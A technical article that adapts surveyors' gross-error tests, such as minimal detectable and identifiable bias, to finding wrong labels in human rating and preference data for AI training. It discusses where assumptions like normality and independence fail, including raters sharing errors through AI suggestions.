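*Robust fitting* replaces least squares with a method that large errors affect less. One common choice minimises the sum of the absolute residuals instead of their squares. On the original worked example, this gives D's label a residual of −4, compared with −2.15 under least squares. Only three other labels have nonzero residuals, each of one point, so the error no longer spreads across the table.

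An analyst can compute the fit quickly by repeating ordinary least squares, each time giving less weight to labels with large residuals. Baselga and colleagues compared this shortcut with a slower search for the true minimum and found almost no difference on their network. The analyst still has to decide how large a residual is too large, because the fit doesn't set a limit. The fit also can't settle a tie. With C's second slip included, any quality for item 3 within a two-point range gives the same total.

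Chong's own method starts with a small set of measurements that fit well, two more than there are unknowns, and tests them with tau. It then adds the others one at a time in order of their residuals. In 300 test samples, the number of wrong measurements was half the number of redundant ones. The method isolated every error in all 235 samples that had errors above 25σ or came from laboratory photographs, and in 55 of the 65 simulated samples with errors up to 25σ. Only these 65 samples resemble ratings, because an error on a scale from 1 to 5 cannot exceed four points, which is 8σ when σ is half a point.

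*Exhaustive search* tries removing each label, then each pair, each triple and so on, and compares the fits. It avoids the main weakness of iterative removal, which cannot undo an early mistake. Baselga and colleagues compared three methods on their 20 height differences, with f = 10 and errors of roughly 5σ to 10σ. These conditions are close to those of a small rating table. In the results below, the robust fitting column takes as many of the largest residuals as there were errors and counts how many belonged to wrong measurements.

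| Errors planted | Iterative removal | Robust fitting | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found it | 1 of 1 | Found it |
| 2 | Found both | 2 of 2 | Found both |
| 3 | Found all 3 | 3 of 3 | Found all 3 |
| 4 | Found 2, blamed 1 sound | 4 of 4 | Found all 4 |
| 5 | Found 3, blamed 1 sound | 4 of 5 | Found 3, blamed 2 sound |

The count overstates how well robust fitting works, because an analyst would not know how many of the largest residuals to treat as errors. With four errors, the fourth-largest residual was only slightly larger than that of a sound measurement. Baselga and colleagues tried one arrangement of errors for each row, so each method could fail at a different point in other cases. When there are five errors, which is half the redundancy, they recommend measuring everything again.

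The number of sets an exhaustive search must check rises steeply with the number of labels. A table of 20 labels with up to five errors has 21,699 possible sets to remove. Lehmann and Lösler count about 79 million for 100 measurements, which a modern computer can handle, but 1,000 labels would have more than eight trillion. With rating data, an analyst could run iterative removal on the whole dataset and search exhaustively only on the few items it flags. On item 3 of the modified example, comparing the six possible pairs would be enough to show that the pair C and D nearly ties with the pair A and B.

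Removing more labels always improves the fit, so an exhaustive search also needs a rule for when to stop. *Information criteria* supply one by adding a penalty for each extra error term in the model. For known σ, Lehmann and Lösler's corrected Akaike criterion (AICc) amounts to

T + 2kn / (n − k − 1),

where T is the global statistic and k is the number of unknowns, including one for each suspected error. The analyst chooses the set of suspects with the lowest value. For the original example, AICc is 64.7 with no suspects, 40.8 with D's label as the only one, and at least 47.9 with any two. It therefore selects D's label alone, with no significance level to choose. In the modified example, the two competing pairs differ by only 0.5. Lehmann and Lösler advise against choosing between models this close.

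The methods can give different results even on simple data. Lehmann and Lösler fitted a straight line to ten values, in units of σ: −5, seven zeros, 3 and 5. Iterative removal flagged only the first value. Choosing the set with the smallest p-value, the one least likely to look so bad by chance, flagged the first and the last two. AICc flagged the first and last when they gave the suspected values error terms, and also the ninth when they deleted those values instead.

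AICc also makes it too easy to add suspects in large tables. With four raters and 100 items, adding the first suspect raises the penalty by 3.66, so AICc flags any label with |w| above √3.66 = 1.91. About 22 of 400 sound labels would exceed that limit, whereas the Bonferroni limit of 3.84 would usually flag none. AICc is best used only for small tables, where the penalty is larger. In the worked example, it is equivalent to a limit of 2.63 for the first suspect.

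## How large an error must be before it is caught

Before collecting any labels, an analyst can work out how large an error the local test would catch. The redundancy numbers depend only on which rater labels which item, so the analyst can compute them from the planned assignments. The other inputs are σ, which the analyst can estimate from a pilot, and the error rates the analyst will accept for the test.

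### The minimal detectable bias

An error of ∇ in label k changes the residual e_k by r_k∇, so it shifts the average value of w = e_k / (σ√r_k) by

∇√r_k / σ.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test flags a label when |w| exceeds 2.576. Ordinary error still scatters w around its new average with a standard deviation of 1. For w to pass the limit 80% of the time, the average has to lie 0.842 above it. The required shift is therefore δ = 2.5758 + 0.8416 = 3.417, and solving for ∇ gives

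MDB = σδ / √r_k.

This is the minimal detectable bias (MDB), the smallest error in label k that the test catches with the stated probability. Baarda called it a boundary value, though the test also catches some smaller errors and misses some larger ones. In the worked example of four raters and five items, r_k is 0.6 and σ is 0.5, so the MDB is 2.21 points. D's estimated error of 3.58 points was well above it.

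Some formulas replace the shift δ with its square, the chi-square non-centrality parameter λ, which is 11.7 here. Rofatto and colleagues' 2018 review uses the square root of λ in its formula for the MDB, but a figure caption gives λ as 3.417, which is actually the square root. A reader who put that number into the formula as λ would get an MDB 54% of the correct size, and the test would catch an error that small 23% of the time. A later preprint by Rofatto, Matsuoka and colleagues, *Which Are the Effects of Hard and Soft Equality Constraints* (2020), states the relation correctly.

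### What extra raters buy

The simplest case is one item rated by n people whose biases are zero or already known. The item's estimated quality is the mean of its labels, and each label has r_k = 1 − 1/n. An undetected error of ∇ moves the mean by ∇/n. The table uses a 1% false-alarm rate and 80% power, and its last two columns assume σ = 0.8 on a five-point scale.

| Raters | r_k | MDB | Effect on the item mean | MDB in points | Effect in points |
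|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | No limit | None | No limit |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.83σ | 2.42σ | 3.87 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4.19σ | 1.40σ | 3.35 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3.95σ | 0.99σ | 3.16 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3.82σ | 0.76σ | 3.06 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 3.60σ | 0.36σ | 2.88 | 0.29 |

Adding raters only slightly lowers the size of error that the test can catch, but it greatly reduces how far a missed error shifts the mean. Going from three raters to ten lowers the MDB by 14% and the shift caused by an error of that size by 74%. Even with unlimited raters, the MDB would not fall below 3.42σ, because the suspect label still contains its own ordinary error.

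Reducing σ is more effective than adding raters. If clearer guidelines brought σ down from 0.8 to 0.6, the MDB with three raters would be 2.51 points. At σ = 0.8, it would stay at or above 2.73 points with any number of raters.

With σ = 0.8, the test reliably catches only errors of about three points or more. The chance of catching smaller ones is low:

| Size of error | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
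|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| 2 points | 30% | 37% | 42% |
| 3 points | 69% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 points | 93% | 97% | 98% |

An item that deserves a 3 can't receive a label more than two points off, so the test will miss most single errors on items in the middle of the scale, even with ten raters.

These figures also assume that false alarms on 1% of sound labels are acceptable. With five raters per item, the Bonferroni limit of 3.84 for 400 labels raises the MDB to 4.19 points. The scale spans only four points, so no possible error would have an 80% chance of detection. An analyst who wants to find errors in a large set of ratings this noisy will have to review many sound labels as well.

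Surveyors use "internal reliability" for how large an error must be to be detected, and "external reliability" for the effect of an undetected error on the results. *On the Reliability of Mixed LS Adjustment Models* (Even-Tzur, 2023) relates both to h = 1 − r, the weight of a measurement in its own fitted value. For a single item with n labels, the fitted value is the mean of the labels, so h is 1/n. With two raters, h is 1/2, so a wrong label has as much weight in the mean as the only label that can contradict it.

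Even-Tzur advises keeping h below 0.5 and cites the statistician Peter Huber's suggestion of around 0.2, which would mean five raters per item. This is a rule of thumb, and the table shows no sudden improvement at five. With five raters, an error equal to the MDB would still move the mean by 1.7 of its standard errors, compared with 2.4 with three raters and 1.1 with ten.

### Detecting an error and finding it

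The minimal detectable bias (MDB) concerns whether the test raises an alarm when a label is wrong. The analyst also needs the wrong label to stand out more than the others, which is harder because the residuals are correlated.

On a single item, each label has a residual variance of σ²(1 − 1/n), and any two residuals have a covariance of −σ²/n. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of

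−1 / (n − 1).

An error that shifts one label's w by 3.42 therefore shifts the others by 3.42/(n − 1) in the opposite direction. With ten raters that is only 0.38, but with three it is 1.71. With two raters the correlation is −1, so the test can never distinguish between their labels. Having both raters label hundreds more items doesn't help, because their residuals on each item are still equal and opposite.

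In a 2020 preprint, Rofatto and colleagues call this statistical overlap and give an example from a survey network of 12 height differences. Two points in the network had only two measurements each, and the test could not separate the measurements in either pair. Treating the heights of those two points as known reduced the correlation within each pair from 1.0 to 0.4. A gold item can help in the same way, because its known answer provides a comparison that doesn't depend on another rater.

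With more than two raters, the test can identify the bad label, but it may flag a sound one instead. Removing a sound label while the bad one stays in the data is called wrong exclusion, and it does more harm than missing the error. Suppose one of three raters is three points too high. If the analyst misses the error, the item's mean is one point too high. If the analyst removes a sound label instead, the mean is 1.5 points too high.

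The minimal identifiable bias (MIB) is the smallest error for which the test correctly identifies the bad label with a stated probability. Imparato, Teunissen and Tiberius (2018), in *Minimal Detectable and Identifiable Biases for Quality Control*, show that the MIB is never smaller than the MDB from the formula above. The formula therefore gives a safe upper limit on the smallest detectable error, but it can underestimate the smallest identifiable one. One of their test cases takes the mean of four or ten measurements of the same quantity, which is mathematically equivalent to one item with four or ten raters. The difference between detection and identification was small when they kept the overall false-alarm rate low, and grew as they raised it.

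When an item has three raters and one label is wrong by exactly the MDB, which is 4.19σ at the 1% limit, the test flags that label 76.5% of the time, flags a sound one 5.1% of the time and raises no alarm 18.4% of the time. For an 80% chance of flagging the faulty label, the error must be slightly larger, about 4.34σ.

The difference between the MDB and the MIB can be much larger when redundancy is low. Imparato and colleagues also studied a survey triangle with nine measurements and a redundancy of five. At an overall false-alarm rate of 10%, the MDB was 4.2 cm and the MIB was 5.3 cm. In a satellite-positioning example with six measurements and a redundancy of two, the MIB was more than four times the MDB from the formula. Three raters who label the same three items produce nine labels with a redundancy of four, which is between these two cases, so the MDB alone is not a reliable guide for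 a project this small.

### Simulating a labelling plan

No simple formula gives the MIB when many labels are under test, so surveyors estimate it by simulation. The procedure that Imparato and colleagues describe carries over to ratings with little change:

1. Write down the matrix A for the planned assignments and choose a value for σ.
2. Simulate many sets of ordinary errors, with no bad labels, and record the largest |w| in each. The limit for an overall false-alarm rate of 5% is the value that 5% of these maxima exceed.
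3. Add an error of fixed size to one label and simulate many sets again. Count how often the test flags that label, flags a different one or raises no alarm.
4. Repeat with larger errors until the test picks the right label often enough, for example 80% of the time. That error is the label's MIB.
5. Repeat for every label with a different position in the plan.

For ratings, the analyst should also generate complete scores, round them to whole numbers and limit them to the range of the scale. Surveyors don't need this step, but it matters for ratings when σ is less than one point.

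Computing time is unlikely to be a problem. In the 2018 review, Rofatto and colleagues repeated a simulation with a known power of 80%. The standard deviation of the estimated power was 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 runs, 0.4 with 10,000 and 0.07 with 200,000. They recommend 200,000 runs, but 10,000 is enough for ratings, where uncertainty about σ matters far more than simulation error.

Their main example shows why each position in a plan needs its own simulation. They planted one error at a time in a network of six height measurements with a redundancy of three, and ran iterative data snooping at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per test. When the error was between 5.5σ and 6σ, the procedure identified the faulty measurement about 85% of the time for three of the six, but only 59% for the other three. Correlations between test statistics were as high as 0.5 for the group with the lower detection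 rate and about 0.33 for the other group.

The wrong-exclusion rate in the harder group rose from 3.4% for errors just above 3σ to 5.9% for errors just above 5σ, then began to fall. Medium-sized errors are the most likely to cause a wrong exclusion because they are large enough to raise an alarm but too small to stand out clearly. For an 85% chance of correct identification, Rofatto and colleagues give an MIB of about 5.75σ for the easier group and 7.25σ for the harder one. Their published results stop at errors of 6σ, so they don't cover the second figure.

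### Choosing labels, overlap and repeats

A fixed budget of 600 labels covers 600 items once, 200 items three times or 120 items five times. Two labels per item may be enough if someone reviews every item where they differ. Without that review, a project needs at least three, and five makes more sense when each item's score matters, as in a test set. For training data, where small errors may average out over many items, three labels on more items may be better.

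Labels per item are not enough if the analyst must also estimate rater bias. When I raters all label the same J items, every label has

r_k = (1 − 1/I)(1 − 1/J).

The second factor is the need to estimate the biases, which raises the MDB. With four raters, the MDB is 5.58σ if they share two items, 4.41σ for five, 4.16σ for ten and 4.05σ for 20. Unlimited shared items would lower it to 3.95σ, so most of the reduction comes from the first ten. To reach Huber's h of 0.2 with biases included, a project would need six raters who share at least 25 items.

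A rater who shares only one item with the others can't be checked, because any error in that label becomes part of the rater's estimated bias. If a group shares exactly two items, each rater's residuals on the two are equal and opposite, so the test can't show which of the rater's labels is wrong. The practical minimum is three raters per item and three shared items per rater. In real projects, raters rarely all label the same items, so the analyst should compute r_k from the actual assignment plan and look for labels where it is close to zero.

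A plan can have weaknesses that redundancy numbers don't measure. Suppose one team of raters labels the first half of the items and another labels the second half. Each label may have a high r_k, but if the second half scores higher, you can't tell from the data whether its items are better or its raters more generous. Giving both teams some of the same items solves this.

Having one rater score an item twice catches fewer kinds of error than comparing different raters, but it can catch smaller ones. The two labels have r_k = 0.5 and an MDB of 4.83σ, as with two raters, but σ now covers only the rater's inconsistency with themselves. In the earlier study of similar chatbot responses, this σ was about 0.41 points, so a slip of 2.0 points would be detectable. The disagreement between different raters in that study implied a σ of at least 0.66 points, which gives an MDB of at least 2.8 points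 with three raters. A repeat can't reveal a misread instruction, because the rater will probably misread it again, and a third answer may be needed to show which of two conflicting scores was the slip.

### What public preference data allow

Most public human-feedback data are hard to check by these standards. The major preference datasets that Xu and colleagues describe have only one label per item, either original or merged, so an error of any size can go unnoticed if the analyst treats each item's value as unknown.

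A few datasets have more labels per item. The dataset that *ResponseRank* reduced to one label per comparison originally had four, which gives an MDB of 3.95σ for ratings of preference strength. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per comparison for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which gives an MDB of 4.19σ with three labels and 3.82σ with five. Their scale runs from −3 to 3, so it allows larger errors than a five-point scale.

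If σ were one point on that scale, a rater who entered −2 instead of 2 would be caught 76% of the time with three labels and 84% with five. A rater who entered −1 instead of 1 would be caught only 17% of the time with three labels and 22% with five. Both mistakes reverse the preference, so they would do the same damage to a reward model trained only on which response won.

Wang and colleagues' filtering also limits what later checks can find. It left no labels more than two points apart, so the largest possible residual is 1.33 points, which occurs when two labels agree and the third is two points away. At σ = 1, this gives |w| = 1.63, below the limit of 2.576, so no comparison that survived the filter could fail the test. To check the raters' original work, an analyst would need all the labels from before the filtering.

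## Where the assumptions fail for human feedback

The limits and detection rates calculated so far depend on four assumptions: ordinary errors are normally distributed, are independent, and have a known and constant σ, and each item has one true value that every rater is trying to report. Surveying instruments nearly meet these assumptions, but human raters fully meet none of them. Depending on which assumption fails, the tests flag good labels or miss bad ones.

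### Errors that are not normal

Suppose 90% of raters would answer yes to a question and 10% would answer no. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. A "no" is 0.9 below the mean, so its standardised residual is −3. Only 0.27% of values in a normal distribution are at least that far from the mean, but here 10% of the labels are.

The size of the residual depends only on how common the answer is:

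| Share of raters who answer no | Residual of a "no" | Residual of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | −2.00 | 0.50 |
| 10% | −3.00 | 0.33 |
| 5% | −4.36 | 0.23 |
| 2% | −7.00 | 0.14 |

At the surveyors' limit of 3.29, the test flags every "no" if fewer than about 8.5% of raters give that answer, and none if more do. It therefore raises false alarms on one-sided questions and misses errors on divided ones. On an evenly divided question it can't flag anyone, even a rater who answered without reading. Coding comparisons as +1 and −1 doesn't help, because it doubles both the residual and the standard deviation, so their ratio stays the same. Models built for categorical labels avoid the problem.

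Rating scales have more values, but they are still bounded. If a rater has a bias of +1 and a reply is so good that everyone gives it the maximum rating of 5, the additive model predicts a 6 from this rater, so the 5 has a residual of −1. With σ = 0.5 and r_k = 0.6, as in the worked example, w is −2.58, which is just past the 1% limit even though the rater did nothing wrong.

Rounding also causes false alarms when σ is small compared with the steps of the scale. If an item's quality is 4 and σ is 0.2, a rater enters a different label only when the underlying error exceeds half a point, or 2.5σ, which happens 1.2% of the time. The recorded label is then off by a full point, or 5σ. Normally distributed errors would be that large less than once in a million labels.

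Researchers still apply limits based on the normal distribution to ratings like these. In *Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected over 540 evaluations from students who worked with a chatbot for 20 minutes and then scored it from 1 to 5 on nine aspects. To check agreement, they counted scores more than three standard deviations from the mean and found less than 3% on most aspects, which they considered in line with theory. A normal distribution would put only 0.27% of scores that far from the mean, so a rate of 3% would be about eleven times the expected rate.

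A low outlier rate is also weak evidence of agreement, because the standard deviation is calculated from the same scores being tested. If half the raters gave a 1 and half gave a 5, the standard deviation would be 2 and no score would be an outlier. The rule can also flag scores on only one side of the mean. One chatbot averaged 4.44 for response speed, so a 1 could be an outlier but a 5, only 0.56 above the mean, could not.

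Studies of image quality often use a rule from the International Telecommunication Union that allows for ratings that aren't normally distributed. *Multi-Dimensional Quality Assessment for Text-to-3D Assets* (2025) describes a version that starts by computing each item's kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. If the ratings look normal, the limit is two standard deviations from the item's mean. Otherwise it is √20 (about 4.47) standard deviations. By Chebyshev's inequality, no distribution has more than 5% of its values that far from its mean.

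*MIEScore* (2026), a study of AI-edited images, used the same two limits and removed 5.24% of its ratings. A limit of two standard deviations would remove 4.55% of normally distributed ratings even if all of them were sound, so most of the ratings it discarded may have been fine.

Rules of this kind can't flag anything on small panels because, as in Pope's test, the distance they measure has a ceiling. Among n labels, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For the labels 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, the 1 is only 1.79 standard deviations away. A two-sigma rule needs at least six raters per item to flag a label, a three-sigma rule needs 11, and the √20 rule needs 22.

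*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with 1.483 times the median distance from that median. It flags scores more than 3.5 of these units from the median. One extreme score can't inflate the unit, but on a five-point scale the rule tends to flag either every score that differs from the median or none. With an odd number of whole-number scores, the median distance is also a whole number. If it is 0, because more than half the raters agree, the rule flags any score that differs from theirs. If it is 1, the rule flags nothing, because the limit is 5.2 points and scores on the scale differ by at most 4.

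An analyst can check the normal limits by running the test on labels already reviewed by hand. If a 1% limit flags 4% of the labels the reviewer found sound, the errors aren't normal or σ is wrong.

### Errors that raters share

Raters may share only part of their error on an item. If two raters' errors on the same item have correlation ρ, each error consists of a shared part with variance ρσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part shifts the item's mean but leaves the residuals unchanged, as fully shared errors do.

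For n raters, the variance of the mean is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, instead of σ²/n. With five raters:

| ρ | Variance of the mean | Equivalent number of independent raters | Residual variance compared with ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20σ² | 5.0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.28σ² | 3.6 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.44σ² | 2.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.60σ² | 1.7 | 50% |

At ρ = 0.3, even an unlimited number of raters would be no better than 3.3 independent ones.

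Shared error makes the global test easier to pass. In a table with f = 12 and ρ = 0.3, the statistic averages 8.4 instead of 12, and the chance of exceeding the limit of 21.03 falls from 5% to 0.3%. The lower limit of the two-sided test would reject such a table only about 10% of the time. The local test catches individual slips slightly more often, because the residuals scatter less.

Estimating σ from the residuals makes the problem harder to see. The estimate contains only the individual part, so the test appears well calibrated, but the analyst would calculate the variance of a five-rater mean as 0.14σ² when it is actually 0.44σ².

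If only some raters share an error, the test can flag the wrong person. Suppose a reply deserves a 2, but four of its five raters follow an AI tool that suggests a 4. The fifth rater's 2 has a residual of −1.6. With σ = 0.5, its w is −3.58, while each of the four wrong labels has a w of 0.89.

Raters can share an error because of bad instructions, a common taste for long or confident replies, or, more recently, their use of the same AI tools. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of AI tools in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, five raters tagged each of 200 excerpts from recorded community conversations about health and vaccines. Some raters worked unaided, while others saw tags suggested by GPT-4 in one of three formats. The table gives the share of GPT-4's tags that the raters also applied.

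| Raters who applied the tag | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The highest rate of unanimous agreement, 38%, came from an interface that had already highlighted the suggested tags. The suggestions also changed the dataset's labels. Majority vote assigned one tag, for people who base vaccine decisions on data, to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them.

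Raters failed 11.6% of the comprehension checks overall, and the suggestions didn't significantly change that rate, so such checks wouldn't reveal the suggestions' influence. Five raters who have all seen the same suggestion no longer give independent opinions, although the experiment doesn't show that they were wrong to accept it, because the tags are matters of judgement and there was no independent answer key.

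The effect of AI suggestions can be smaller. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found that raters who saw AI suggestions while labelling videos agreed with each other somewhat more than unaided raters did (0.67 versus 0.62 on a measure of agreement), but their labels moved no further from a consensus baseline. That baseline combined the labels of all six raters, so it may have hidden part of any shift. The effect also varies between people. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that raters with a favourable view of AI left more wrong suggestions uncorrected, while sceptics were more accurate overall but also changed more correct suggestions.

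Using different AI tools may not make raters independent either. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared language models from five developers with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, two models' scores correlated at 0.356 on average, almost the same as the 0.357 between two humans, but a model's and a human's correlated at only 0.207. On a question with a checkable answer, the model-human correlation rose to 0.418, close to the 0.474 between humans. So if each rater consults a different chatbot on a subjective question, their agreement may reflect what the chatbots have in common.

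Nobody knows how common AI use is among workers who label preferences. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers, and 14 of the 44 had seen suspiciously similar answers from different workers. The paper also cites Zhang and colleagues' finding that 34% of participants on the Prolific platform admitted using a language model for open-ended questions. Both findings concern written answers. AI use is probably harder to spot in preference labelling, because a click on one of two replies has no writing style.

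An analyst can estimate ρ from gold items by subtracting the known answer from each label and correlating the raters' errors. With 50 gold items and a true ρ of 0.3, the estimate for one pair of raters has a standard error of about 0.13, so averaging over many pairs helps. The estimate may be too low, because gold items tend to be easy and raters may share more error on hard ones. To check for AI use, a team could supervise a few raters and test whether the other raters' labels are noticeably closer to those of popular chatbots than the supervised raters' labels are.

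### Errors of unequal size

Some items are harder to judge than others. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers gave 165 US crowd workers 20 texts each from published coding tasks. Language models had agreed most on half of the texts and least on the other half. The workers disagreed more on the ambiguous texts, whether the researchers measured ambiguity by disagreement among models or among other people.

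A single σ therefore causes false alarms on ambiguous items and missed errors on clear ones. In the constructed example below, half the items have σ = 0.5 and half have σ = 1, but the analyst uses the pooled value of 0.79 for all of them. Each item has five raters, and the intended false-alarm rate is 1%.

| Items | True σ | Sound labels flagged | Error caught 80% of the time | The same with the correct σ |
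|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.5 | 0.005% | 2.75 points | 1.91 points |
| Ambiguous | 1.0 | 4.2% | 3.22 points | 3.82 points |

Almost all false alarms are on ambiguous items. Deleting the flagged labels makes these items look clearer than they are, and usually leaves two-point errors on the clear items in the data.

A rater's errors can also change over a project. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three raters labelling tweet sentiment in batches. The median time per label fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth, and all three raters gave longer runs of the same label. Throughout the project, the raters disagreed most often about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and these disagreements increased in the late batches. The pattern suggests fatigue, although practice would also make raters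 faster. Speed alone is a poor way to find bad labels, because time per label was almost the same for tweets on which the raters agreed and those on which they didn't.

Long runs of one label suggest that a rater's successive errors are related. A rater who slowly becomes stricter during a session, moving from a bias of +0.5 to −0.5, has an average bias of zero. The additive model then gives residuals of about half a point at both ends of the session, even if the rater made no individual mistakes.

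To check for unequal errors, an analyst can group the residuals by rater, type of item and position in the session, then compare the variances. Single items have too few labels for this comparison. With five labels, the 95% confidence interval for an item's σ runs from 0.60 to 2.87 times the estimate.

### Items without one stable value

The model's most basic assumption is that each item has a quality for raters to report. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed part of a preference dataset from Anthropic. They attributed 28% of their annotators' disagreements to the subjectivity of the question, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion, leaving about 6% that could have been plain mistakes.

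The model removes constant differences in strictness between raters. Raters who apply different criteria are a bigger problem, because whether the test flags an honest label depends on who else rated the item. Suppose 70% of raters value thoroughness and give a long reply a 5, while 30% value brevity and give it a 2, with σ = 0.8, a panel of six and no other error.

| Panel | w of each 2 | Result at the 1% limit |
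|---|---|---|
| One 2, five 5s | −3.42 | The 2 is over the limit |
| Two 2s, four 5s | −2.74 | Both 2s are over the limit |
| Three 2s, three 5s | −2.05 | No label is over the limit |

About 63% of such panels will contain one or two raters who value brevity, so the test will usually treat an honest label as an error. When a panel is evenly split, the global test fails, but the local test does not single out any rater.

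Some comparisons have no right answer. Yeh and colleagues found pairs in which both replies were harmful or wrong. Without a "both are bad" option, raters had to choose at random or rely on trivial details. If they all rely on the same detail, their labels will agree.

Raters also change their minds. In the three-day repeat experiment described earlier, participants chose the same chatbot response only 68% of the time. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters rescored a set of texts for subjectivity. Their second scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than with their own first scores. Some convergence is expected because the set included texts on which they had originally disagreed strongly, but a rater reporting a fixed value would not have moved so far.

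Of the three 2026 papers on this problem, two report measurements and the third proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked whether raters contradicted themselves in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, which use 100-point scales. They paired nearly identical items scored by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One PRISM rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a standard greeting.

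The PluriHarms count overstates the inconsistency, because it includes prompts that differ in meaning as well as wording. In 281 comparisons of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, the scores differed by 16 to 30 points in 12.5% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One rater gave one version of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor a score of 100 and the other a score of 0. The comparisons covered only three pairs of prompts, so the percentages might be quite different for other content.

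These figures give a rough idea of how large an error must be for the local test to detect it. Even if all the other scores had matched exactly, the formula for repeated ratings would give a σ of at least 9.5 points. With five raters, the minimal detectable bias (MDB) would then be at least 36 points on the 100-point scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters in PluriHarms changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. A simulation in an appendix repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Since choosing either half changes some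 labels, part of the effect may come from using fewer raters.

The measure behind these results compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across prompts drawn at random from the same rater's work. It doesn't use repeated items, so a rater who thinks one privacy request is harmless and another is dangerous can count as inconsistent. The 18.6% shows that the choice of raters affects the outcome, but not that the excluded raters were wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

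Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested raters for what psychologists call choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has changed your answer. Fifty participants chose the better of two chatbot replies and then explained each choice on a separate page. On four trials per person, that page showed the reply they had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four. One person praised the swapped reply for being "specific and accurate".

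The explanation page didn't show the two replies side by side, so the result partly reflects poor memory for unfamiliar text and doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary. But a rater who sees only the recorded answer may sincerely defend a mistake. A better way to check a suspect label is to show the rater the whole item again, with the earlier answer hidden.

Wu also flipped labels at random in a preference dataset and trained reward models on it. For a small model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved when 16% of labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at 33%. With 10% wrong, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer watching accuracy would probably not notice. Flipping the 30% of labels with the narrowest gaps did far more damage than flipping the 30% with the widest. In the three-day experiment, raters were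 also least consistent on close comparisons.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions change what raters prefer. They report no measurements, but set out five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study. In their model, the recorded preference is an average over the states raters are in when they choose. The effect of these states fades as the number of labels grows if they vary independently around a stable preference, but it remains if most raters are under similar strain for months. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with less from people who rank chatbot replies. A team could check for the effect by giving raters some of the same items early and late in a project.

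Repeating items for the same rater also helps measure unstable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. For five raters with 2,000 labels each, repeating 5% adds 500 labels.

### Repairs and their limits

Non-normal errors are the easiest to allow for. Instead of using a normal table, the analyst can set the limit at the value that 1% of hand-checked sound labels exceed. About ten of every 1,000 such labels exceed that limit, which is enough for a rough estimate. Large datasets need much stricter limits. For 10,000 labels, the Bonferroni limit allows each one only a one in 200,000 chance of a false alarm, and no team can check enough labels to estimate that limit directly. The analyst can estimate it by simulating rounded, bounded scores, but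 its accuracy then depends on the assumed distribution of errors.

The analyst can correct for unequal variance by giving each group of items or raters its own σ in the covariance matrix Q. If a rater drifts, the analyst can estimate a separate bias for each batch, though this uses up some redundancy. Teams can reduce disagreement over criteria by asking raters to judge accuracy, length and tone separately, and by adding a "both are bad" option.

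Shared error is harder to repair. The analyst can use an estimate of ρ from gold items to report a more realistic uncertainty for each item's mean, but the estimate doesn't show which items are wrong. Preventing the error is more useful, for example by not showing raters AI suggestions. It is difficult to stop raters from using AI on their own. Velutharambath and colleagues note that measures such as disabling copy and paste reduce AI use but don't eliminate it.

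No adjustment to the test can find an error that every rater shares on an ordinary item. Testing for one on item 3 would mean adding a column to the matrix A with a 1 for every label on that item. But A already contains this column, which represents item 3's quality, so no number of labels can separate the shared error from the item's quality.

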